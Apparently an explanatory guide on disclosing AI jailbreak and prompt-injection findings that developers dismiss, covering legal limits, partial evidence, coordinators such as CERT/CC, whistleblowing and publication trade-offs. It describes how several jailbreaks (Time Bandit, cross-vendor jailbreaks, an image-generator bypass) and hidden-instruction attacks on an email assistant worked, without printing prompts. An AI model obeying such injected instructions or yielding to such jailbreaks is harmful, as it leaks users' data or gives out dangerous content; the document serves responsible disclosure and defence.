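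The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is helping the Home Office design the conditions. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists three aims for them: preventing leaks, setting clear limits on the tests and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the Lords, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened the scheme beyond images of children, so that it can also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The offences listed in the Act include both making and distributing indecent images of children. The regulations could therefore allow a tester to show results to the developer, which an ordinary red-teamer must not do.

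AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations to test, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. A developer that has dismissed a finding could therefore be one of the few bodies allowed to check it. The Act lets developers seek permission to test but doesn't require them to. The children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be compulsory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. The government could also help outside red-teamers with a smaller change, by requiring authorised testers to accept their suggestions and tell them whether the suspected flaw was real.

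The Act also creates a new offence of making or possessing a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. This could affect people who never run their exploit. A "thing" can be a program or information in electronic form, so a saved prompt written for that purpose might count. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026. The regulations could exempt authorised testers, but the exemption would not cover a red-teamer who kept such a file in case the developer changed its mind.

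### Evidence that stops short of full proof

When the proof is dangerous text written by the model, the developer may already have a copy. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer keeps logs, the red-teamer can report which account they used, when, and how many attempts they made, then delete their own copy of the text. The developer's staff can read the exchange in the logs, so nobody has to send it again. This doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves, or if the developer isn't willing to look.

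Red-teamers can test a safeguard with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous answer. A developer that filters questions about biological weapons could add a made-up topic to the blocked list, such as the recipe for an invented pudding. A red-teamer who obtained the recipe would have shown that they could get past the filter. Without the developer's help, a red-teamer would have to choose a mild topic that the model already refuses. Someone testing whether an image generator will undress people should use a photograph of themselves, because merely requesting a fake intimate image of another adult without their consent can be an offence in England and Wales.

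A test on a stand-in doesn't prove the most important point, that the technique works on the real subject. Developers may protect the worst subjects more strongly, so a developer can reply that the red-teamer only beat a weaker safeguard. AISI describes the methods companies have used in place of direct tests for child abuse images as "indirect and imperfect". The red-teamer's best response is to ask the developer to try the same technique on the real subject. For illegal images, the developer could disconnect the image generator and check only whether the filter would have let the request through.

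Partial answers are stronger evidence, but they don't show that the whole answer is usable. Suppose a red-teamer stops the model after two correct steps of a ten-step procedure. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The developer could reasonably say the rest might be nonsense. But the procedure might be dangerous even with one mistake, since a skilled person could correct it.

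If a red-teamer blacks out the dangerous parts of a complete answer, the developer can't check them and may suspect that the red-teamer invented them. The red-teamer can send a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate and that changes if the file does. A trusted person who later reads the original can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file since. The hash doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, so the developer's logs are still better evidence. Redaction doesn't help with illegal images, because the red-teamer has already committed the offence by making the original.

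If a model's answer is too dangerous to share widely, an expert can judge it and report only a verdict. The expert might hold a government security clearance or work at an institution that already handles such material. To make the verdict more convincing, the red-teamer and the developer should agree on the marking scheme beforehand, and two experts should mark the answers separately. The experts should also mark answers found with an ordinary search engine, without knowing which answers came from the model. This would test the common objection that the model only repeated public information.

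Expert grading still can't show that the instructions work. The developer may also ask for reasons that the expert can't give without revealing the dangerous details. Numbers alone can also mislead. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, a paper from the industry group Tech Coalition, notes that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more or got better at detecting them, so the verdict should come with the number of attempts.

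A government institute can provide the experts, secure computers and legal authority that an individual lacks. Its result would be harder to dismiss, but would apply only to the version and settings the institute tested. A developer could reply that it has since changed the model, or that the institute tested the model without the filters applied to customers. The institute may also share its result only with the developer, leaving the red-teamer unable to contest a second dismissal. It should at least tell the red-teamer whether it reproduced the finding, since this reveals nothing about the method.

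The developers' own biology bounties permit testers to attempt a full demonstration and provide staff who can judge the answers. But OpenAI's bounty required answers to all five of its questions, so a technique that reliably answered three could be dangerous without meeting that requirement. An unclaimed prize would also be weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work, because the developer decides who may enter and the most capable attackers are unlikely to apply.

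Each of these methods leaves a gap in the evidence that a developer can use to dismiss the finding again, and the red-teamer often can't fill it safely or legally. The developer usually can, at least for dangerous text, by running the complete test on its own servers and having its own experts read the answers. A developer that asks for full proof should say whether it has run that test. If the attack failed in the test, the red-teamer should take the result seriously. But the lack of full proof is a poor reason to close the report if the developer hasn't run the test and won't let anyone else run it.

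## Taking the finding to a third party

A red-teamer who can't persuade the developer in private can still take the finding to a third party without making it public. Few third parties can order a fix, but the others can check the finding, bring it to more senior people or warn others at risk.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty platform | Ask the developer to reread the report or explain its decision | Overrule the developer, which is its client |
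| CERT/CC | Test the finding, contact several developers and publish after 45 days | Force a repair |
| Organisation that assigns CVEs | Give the flaw a public identifier | Make the developer accept that it is a vulnerability |
| AI security institute | Test the model with its own experts | Order a change, unless it has a regulator's powers |
| Regulator | Investigate, and sometimes penalise the developer | Act on a flaw that breaks none of the laws it enforces |
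| Business customer | Switch the product off or demand a repair under its contract | Protect the developer's other customers |
| Journalist | Question the developer and tell the public | Keep the finding private for long |

A confidentiality agreement may rule out most of these options. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that the agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties stop researchers from telling governments without the company's consent. The agreements also don't clearly let a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets researchers report to other affected companies. A red-teamer who might need outside help should read the agreement before joining a programme.

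### Mediators and coordinators

A bounty platform is the easiest third party to start with, because its staff can usually already read the rejected report. Mediation by the platform suits cases where the developer has made a simple mistake, as when Anthropic closed Rehberger's October 2025 report contrary to its own scope rules. It is less promising when the developer says the behaviour is intended, because the developer writes the programme's rules and pays the platform.

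CERT/CC is independent of the developer and handles reports through a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. In its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CERT/CC asks for a technical description, the access an attacker would need and, if possible, a proof of concept. Finders may use a pseudonym, but CERT/CC passes their contact details to vendors unless the finders object. CISA, which sponsors the service, announced that it would launch its own new system, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. It planned to require all reports to CISA to go through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

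In November 2024 Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak, later called Time Bandit, that made ChatGPT give instructions for making weapons and malware. SC Media reported that he first tried to reach OpenAI directly, without success. According to heise online, OpenAI referred him to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and several US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. He then reported the jailbreak through VINCE.

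CERT/CC's staff tested the jailbreak themselves and described the results in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). ChatGPT removed their prompt for breaking its usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published on 30 January, 45 days later. By then OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and thanked Kuszmar for finding it. The deadline probably helped, though OpenAI had never flatly refused the report and might have acted without it. Kuszmar also got independent confirmation, which is harder for a developer to dismiss than a stranger's transcript.

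How well this process suits AI is still unsettled. Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Its leaders presented early lessons at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes conversations with AI developers as more varied than those with traditional vendors. The two sides may not share expectations about disclosure, or even agree on what "fixing" a flaw means.

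*Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further, arguing that adapting existing processes to AI security is doomed to fail, partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability. Time Bandit weakens the strongest version of that claim, since an existing process got a response about a new kind of flaw. But it involved one product with an obvious owner, and blocking one jailbreak is much easier than stopping jailbreaks in general.

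### A CVE without the developer's agreement

A CVE could have warned users of Cursor and of the coding agents Guan tested, whose makers published no advisory, although it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

Many vendors assign CVE identifiers for their own products, so the company that dismissed the finding may also be the first to decide whether it deserves one. Cattell and colleagues explain that MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the CVE programme, handles disputes. For example, a red-teamer can appeal to MITRE if Apache rejects a report on one of its projects. CERT/CC can also issue identifiers.

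The red-teamer's chances of getting a third party to formally recognise a flaw depend on the product. In 2021, CERT/CC's own staff were still treating CVEs for machine learning flaws as a thought experiment (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). Three years later, Cattell and colleagues counted only two such CVEs that MITRE had recognised. They also described a way to defeat Cylance's malware detector, for which CERT/CC published a note but no CVE was issued. CVEs were also rare for services that run on the developer's servers.

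Coding agents have received several CVEs. These agents run on the user's machine and have version numbers, so users can look up a CVE to see what to update. Customers of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so a plain warning about which feature to avoid would be more useful to them.

### Why several developers may need to know

Many companies build on the same few models, and developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak written for one model may also work on competitors' models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warned that researchers often told only one developer and left other affected firms exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and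 Gleave want those members to publish how much they use the arrangement.

In 2025 CERT/CC coordinated reports of two jailbreaks that worked across the industry. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) reports that almost the same wording worked on every affected service. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak low in severity on its own but thought their reach made an attack more likely.

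CERT/CC gave some developers more warning than others. It notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

The CERT/CC note included a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. A developer can therefore dismiss a finding even when a coordinator reports it. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services but did not name them. Telling several developers helps a red-teamer because they may disagree. If one fixes a flaw that another has called intended behavior, the second has to explain why its customers need less protection.

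### FLARE-AI

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. They built FLARE-AI, a free website that creates one report for many recipients.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. It has up to 30 fields, six of which are required.

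FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Because the file identifies the affected model, the site can suggest the developers, coordinators and incident databases that should receive it. The red-teamer decides who receives the report, and can also download it without sending it to anyone. Some of the databases publish what they receive, so a red-teamer who wants to keep the email assistant's flaw private after a dismissal could select only the assistant's maker, the company that supplied its model and CERT/CC.

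FLARE-AI can send reports into VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff from CERT/CC and the AI response team then review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE and publish a note. FLARE-AI therefore gets the report to CERT/CC, whose staff are left to challenge the developer's dismissal.

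The site launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and the announcement included no usage figures. The site doesn't prepare filings for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as an early step towards a permanent clearinghouse. The clearinghouse they propose would also grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, with outside specialists checking the dangerous answers. This would help with disputes over severity, which the developer now decides alone. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A clearinghouse could have judged the evidence and told other developers about the jailbreak while xAI stayed silent.

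### Governments, customers and the press

A government can do more than any coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic then opened its more permissive reporting programme and worked with other companies on a public scale for rating such jailbreaks. But a shutdown cuts off access to the whole model over a narrow flaw, and Kuszmar's experience with the FBI suggests most individuals can't count on any response. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out how companies and agencies can share AI vulnerability reports, but sharing is voluntary.

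A business that has deployed the email assistant can act without waiting for the developer. It needs to know what an attacker could do and which feature to switch off, but not the malicious message itself. A large customer can also ask the developer questions that the developer would ignore from an outsider. The red-teamer shouldn't offer to sell the customer a fix in the letter that reports the flaw.

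Journalists can check a finding as well as report it, but checking it can produce harmful material. To confirm the Time Bandit jailbreak, the news site BleepingComputer got ChatGPT to write detailed instructions and code for malware, according to SC Media. A red-teamer can reduce this risk by giving the reporter a recording of a harmless test and the name of an expert who has seen the rest of the evidence.

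### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried many of these routes over three months. In his own research, he found a way around some of the guardrails on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image generator that powered Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported it internally on 1 December 2023. Microsoft's security staff closed the case the same day because it didn't seem to affect the company's network or accounts, and suggested he tell OpenAI, according to their reply, which GeekWire published.

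Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded he delete the letter. He did, and later wrote that the department never gave him a reason.

On 30 January 2024, after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI responded that they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. An independent tester could have settled the dispute, but Jones had no obvious way to get one.

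Jones (2024) made his next argument in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board dated 6 March. He offered an archive of more than 200 images and attached a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing. He wrote that innocent prompts such as "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women, while Microsoft advertised the product as suitable for everyone. If the company wouldn't withdraw it, he wanted warnings and a "Mature 17+" rating on the Android app. This claim was better evidence than a more elaborate jailbreak would have been, because anybody could test it without getting around a safeguard.

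Two days later, Microsoft changed Copilot. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that Copilot now blocked several of the prompts behind the disturbing pictures, refused to generate images of children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It could still generate images of violent car crashes. Microsoft never withdrew the product, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

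The press probably had more to do with these changes than the FTC did. CNBC had reproduced some of the images, and two days is very little time for a regulator to act. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the FTC had confirmed only that it received the letter. Still, the letters gave journalists a documented story. Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer. If so, Microsoft had been wrong to treat the matter as OpenAI's to fix.

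### An insider's position and an outsider's

Jones could learn things that an outsider could not. He found that reports sent to the address for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to that team. His internal post about the images got more than 70,000 views.

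However, an employer can order an employee to delete a letter and fire them if they refuse. An outsider who has signed no agreement can ignore such a demand more easily, though they may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Jones kept his job, but other employees can't assume they would.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who warn a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It protects only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal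 channel and monthly updates on each report. An engineer in Jones's position would probably not qualify, because testing was not his job and the harm was not catastrophic. General laws that protect employees who report lawbreaking might still help.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can go straight to the authorities, but if they go public, the directive generally protects them only when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. It could therefore protect a hired red-teamer, but generally not someone testing through a customer account.

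The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff, but a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says the bill would protect people who take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. It would cover Jones's letters to senators more clearly than his LinkedIn post. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill and that its supporters worry about nondisclosure agreements that discourage staff from speaking. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

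All these measures deal with retaliation at work. An outsider has to rely on a safe harbor instead.

### Delays and leaks

If each of 12 recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before the flaw is fixed, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, but each recipient still has a copy.

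AI tools have made secrecy harder to keep and less valuable. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) reproduces a message in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, described being tempted to assume that anything a researcher finds with a language model is trivial for others to find. If so, there is little point in keeping the report secret. The assumption is less safe for a flaw that took a person weeks of careful testing to find. Stanley also raised the risk to secrecy when maintainers use public AI services to write fixes and advisories, in the same message, which Greg (2026) answered on the mailing list.

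A red-teamer can limit leaks by giving most recipients only a description of the harm, and sending the working attack only to those who will test it or fix the flaw. Every developer that has to write a fix should hear on the same day, with the same proposed publication date. Delaying publication matters less for the developer that dismissed the finding, since it wasn't using the time to write a fix. But the other developers need a reasonable period to write theirs, counted from the day they heard.

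## Estimating whether publication would reduce harm

Publishing a flaw reduces harm only if it helps people who can repair or avoid the flaw more than people who want to exploit it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what someone would have to estimate to judge this.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics borrowed from the same field, arguing that malicious people could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it and that secrecy was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know when those arguments hold.

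### Who gains from the information

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would learn the information anyway, because publication adds little danger if they would discover the flaw themselves or hear about it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If everyone relied on it, everyone would publish, so they want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make. A red-teamer can therefore count the chance that attackers will find the flaw in favor of publishing, but not the chance that another researcher will publish it first.

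The danger also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. A theoretical paper may be useless without training and expensive equipment. The people who gain most are those skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing working code extends that zone to people with very little skill, because a finished script takes almost none to use.

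Publication helps defenders if a fix exists and reaches everyone quickly. When the security company Wiz found a way to run commands on GitHub's servers, GitHub fixed its own site within six hours, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Companies that ran their own copies of GitHub's software had to install an update themselves. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

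Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already have the information. A developer that has dismissed a finding already has it, so publication can give the developer a motive to act but little new information. Publication mainly informs customers, other developers and researchers. If none of them can do anything about the flaw, the case for publishing depends entirely on whether it would pressure the developer to act.

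### Three AI findings

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often makes software safer. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. New software flaws are also fairly easy to find, so keeping a flaw secret protects people less.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI because people often use AI to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People could stop trusting voices, but they would lose a useful way of recognising each other. A detector for artificial speech might have to monitor everybody's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and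 would do so more often than publishing software flaws does.

However, they raised these doubts about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating convincing text. A red-teamer has usually found a flaw in a particular product, and the doubts apply to some of these flaws much more than to others.

The email assistant's data leak resembles an ordinary software flaw. Attackers could well find it without help, since the attack is a message in plain English and hidden instructions are a familiar technique. The developer can block the route by which data leaves, and if the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the repair protects every customer at once. Customers can also switch off the sending feature as soon as they hear about it. All of this favours telling customers. The case is weaker for a coding agent installed on people's own computers, because many will be slow to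 update it. Blocking one route is also only a partial fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about publication apply more strongly to jailbreaks. Anyone can paste a published prompt into a chatbot, so publication helps even people with no skill. The developer can often block that prompt quickly, as OpenAI apparently did with Time Bandit, but not jailbreaks in general, and the prompt may still work on competitors' models. Publication doesn't help customers protect themselves either, because the customer is the attacker and the victims may never have used the product. The case for publishing is stronger when the forbidden answers would do little harm, or when buyers such as schools rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

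The developer of an openly released model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can keep a copy. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that a certain phrase makes such a model write insecure code. The victims are the businesses that use the model, and after publication they can filter out the phrase or choose another model. Each business has to do this for itself because the developer can't change the copies others have kept.

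Now suppose the red-teamer discovers an easy way to remove the model's refusals. Someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old copy, which the developer can't fix. The developer can use the finding to improve its next model, but a private report is enough for that. Governments may need to know that the safeguards are easy to remove, but telling them doesn't require publishing the method. Publishing it would probably do more harm than good.

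### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

Evidence from ordinary software supports the claim that publicity makes vendors patch flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If that chance is otherwise constant, an average wait of 30 weeks would fall to about 12. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which suggests that a coordinator adds extra pressure.

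A deadline can have some of this effect before anyone publishes. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found strong evidence that the Zero Day Initiative's deadline, then 182 days, made vendors write patches faster. Only indirect evidence was available for deadlines of 45 and 60 days, and it suggested that these might be too short to be practical.

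Publicity also brings more attacks. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched the computers' download records from 2008 to 2011 for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, attackers had been using a "zero-day", an undisclosed flaw.

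The search found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Bilge and Dumitras also examined other exploited flaws disclosed in those years and found that exploits for 42% of them appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

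Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. The 312 days support Rauch's argument that attackers often know about a flaw long before the public does. But 15 of the 18 secret attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so most potential victims were safe until disclosure. The increase after disclosure is so large partly because there were so few attacks before it. The study can't show how often attackers fail to find a secret flaw, because Bilge and Dumitras looked only at flaws that attackers had found.

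The same problem affects a finding by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the alliance's report that attackers were already using most of 2023's most exploited flaws before they were disclosed. A list of the most exploited flaws will include many that attackers discovered early.

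To estimate what share of flaws attackers exploit, researchers need to start with every published flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) did this for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence that attackers had exploited 2.4% of those affecting 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. For the thousands of smaller and less prominent vendors, the figure was about 1.5%. Some attacks never become known, but attackers probably don't exploit most published flaws.

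Mosk also studied what happened when those organisations began publishing many more flaws. They were members of Project Glasswing and used Anthropic's Mythos model to search their own code. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which had no access to the model. But the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.

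Vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so this is reassuring about publishing repaired flaws but much less so for a red-teamer whose developer has refused to write a fix. Mosk also cites earlier work by Arora and colleagues, which found that both disclosures and patches increase attacks in the short run.

### Published exploit code

Kenna Security, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities, and the research firm Cyentia measured the effect of exploit code more directly in a series of reports. The first, *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw when exploit code existed. Security products detected five times as many attacks when the code came out.

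Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) tested whether defenders benefit when researchers release an exploit before the patch. According to Computer Weekly, researchers released the exploit first in about a third of cases. The study used data from 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organisations and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

- Attacks began 98 days earlier on average when the exploit came before the patch.
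- Organisations took an average of 63 days to repair those flaws, compared with 53 for the others.
- Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code attracted nearly 15 times as much activity, at six times as many organisations.

These figures don't prove that the code caused the attacks, because researchers prefer to write exploits for important flaws in popular products, which attackers also prefer. Kenna had also warned that releasing code might make attacks easier to detect without making them more common, because antivirus companies can use it to write detection signatures (reported in TMCnet, 2020). The 2021 data are evidence against that explanation, since signatures arrived later when the exploit came first.

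The 63 and 53 days measure how long customers took to repair their systems. They are evidence against the claim that a public exploit frightens customers into patching, which Culp had also doubted. SC Magazine reported that customers were almost exactly as likely to apply a fix either way. But the figures don't test Schneier's main argument for demonstration code, which was that it makes a reluctant vendor write the patch. A red-teamer whose finding has been dismissed needs to know how vendors respond, so Arora and colleagues' study is more relevant.

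Mosk's results also suggest that the 15-fold difference exaggerates the effect of exploit code. After the launch, the number of Glasswing organisations' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not detectably increase. Attackers may have limited time and choose only the most profitable flaws. But most of these flaws had fixes, so an exploit for an unfixed flaw could be more attractive to them.

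The dates in all such studies need care. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to establish when attacks began and when patches were released for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a dated patch for only 15.7%. None of the records included the date the vendor was told, so they can't be used to calculate how long vendors took to respond. Most of the attack dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after attacks started.

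In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the attack dates were actually dates when an exploit was published, because one data-collection program had recorded publication as an attack. Anyone using such data would count the same event twice and conclude that exploit code and attacks arrive together. Averages can also mislead. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploits, in which the median time until the exploit appeared was 2 days and the mean was 91.

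### Exploits built from a patch or a rumour

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, proposed a fix for one of its web libraries. The flaw could let visitors request files outside a website's shared folder. Willison (2026) recounted that Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving such requests within about ten minutes, and tl;dr sec reported that they matched the bug's exact pattern. Scanners often send such requests to random websites, so the timing doesn't prove that the proposed fix prompted them.

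In a better test, Madhavapeddy then gave his own AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found the exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available". Anthropic's Claude Fable had refused the task, so he switched to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One developer's safeguards will not delay an attacker for long if another capable model will help.

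AI agents don't always manage to build a working exploit. Mosk cites a test on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120. Those models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones are stronger.

Finding a flaw without any hint has also become easier. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) described how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a real flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. The flaw received a CVE.

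People often cite a much more dramatic statistic. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed exploit as 771 days for 2018, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024. Attackers have probably become faster, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The 2018 median can be lengthened by flaws that attackers first exploited years later, while flaws from 2024 have had much less time to be exploited late. Most of the fall also happened before AI agents were any good at building exploits.

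Better agents strengthen the argument for publication because attackers are more likely to find the flaw anyway. If a beginner could find it in an afternoon, keeping it secret for 30 weeks mainly prevents customers from learning about it. Agents also help defenders. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes an AI system that finds flaws, builds exploits, writes patches and checks that they work, while people choose the targets and supervise. Mosk found no sign that vendors in Glasswing took longer to fix reported flaws, even though they were finding many more.

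But agents also make publication more dangerous. A vague warning used to give customers some time before attackers worked out the details, and now it may give them very little. Someone who could not have built an exploit can ask an agent to build it, which brings unskilled people into what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Small projects may also respond too slowly. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, wrote on a web forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters contained something worth examining.

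For AI products, the danger depends on where the repair happens. If a coding agent's program is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An outsider can't do that with an assistant that runs on the developer's servers, but they may not need to. Someone who hears a rumour that the email assistant forwards documents when a message tells it to already knows almost enough to attack it, and could try a few wordings without any help from AI.

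Agents also weaken Schneier's argument for publishing a working exploit. A developer or large customer with a capable agent can now build its own test from a written description. The developer therefore has less excuse for calling the finding theoretical without testing it, and the red-teamer has less need to publish the code.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the email assistant's flaw would stay unfixed for 30 weeks if the red-teamer kept it private, and attackers have a 2% chance of finding it each week. Once they find it, they attack until the fix arrives. A week counts as a week of attack if they have found the flaw by the end of it.

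The chance that they have found it is 2% by the end of the first week, about 4% by the end of the second (1 − 0.98²) and 45% by the end of the thirtieth (1 − 0.98³⁰). Adding up all 30 chances gives the expected number of weeks of attack:

(1 − 0.98) + (1 − 0.98²) + … + (1 − 0.98³⁰) ≈ 7.7

Now suppose the red-teamer publishes. Attackers learn of the flaw at once and attack three times as much, but the developer fixes it in two weeks. The harm equals that of six weeks of ordinary attack, so publication is slightly better than secrecy. The table shows what happens if attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw each week, or if publication doesn't produce a fix.

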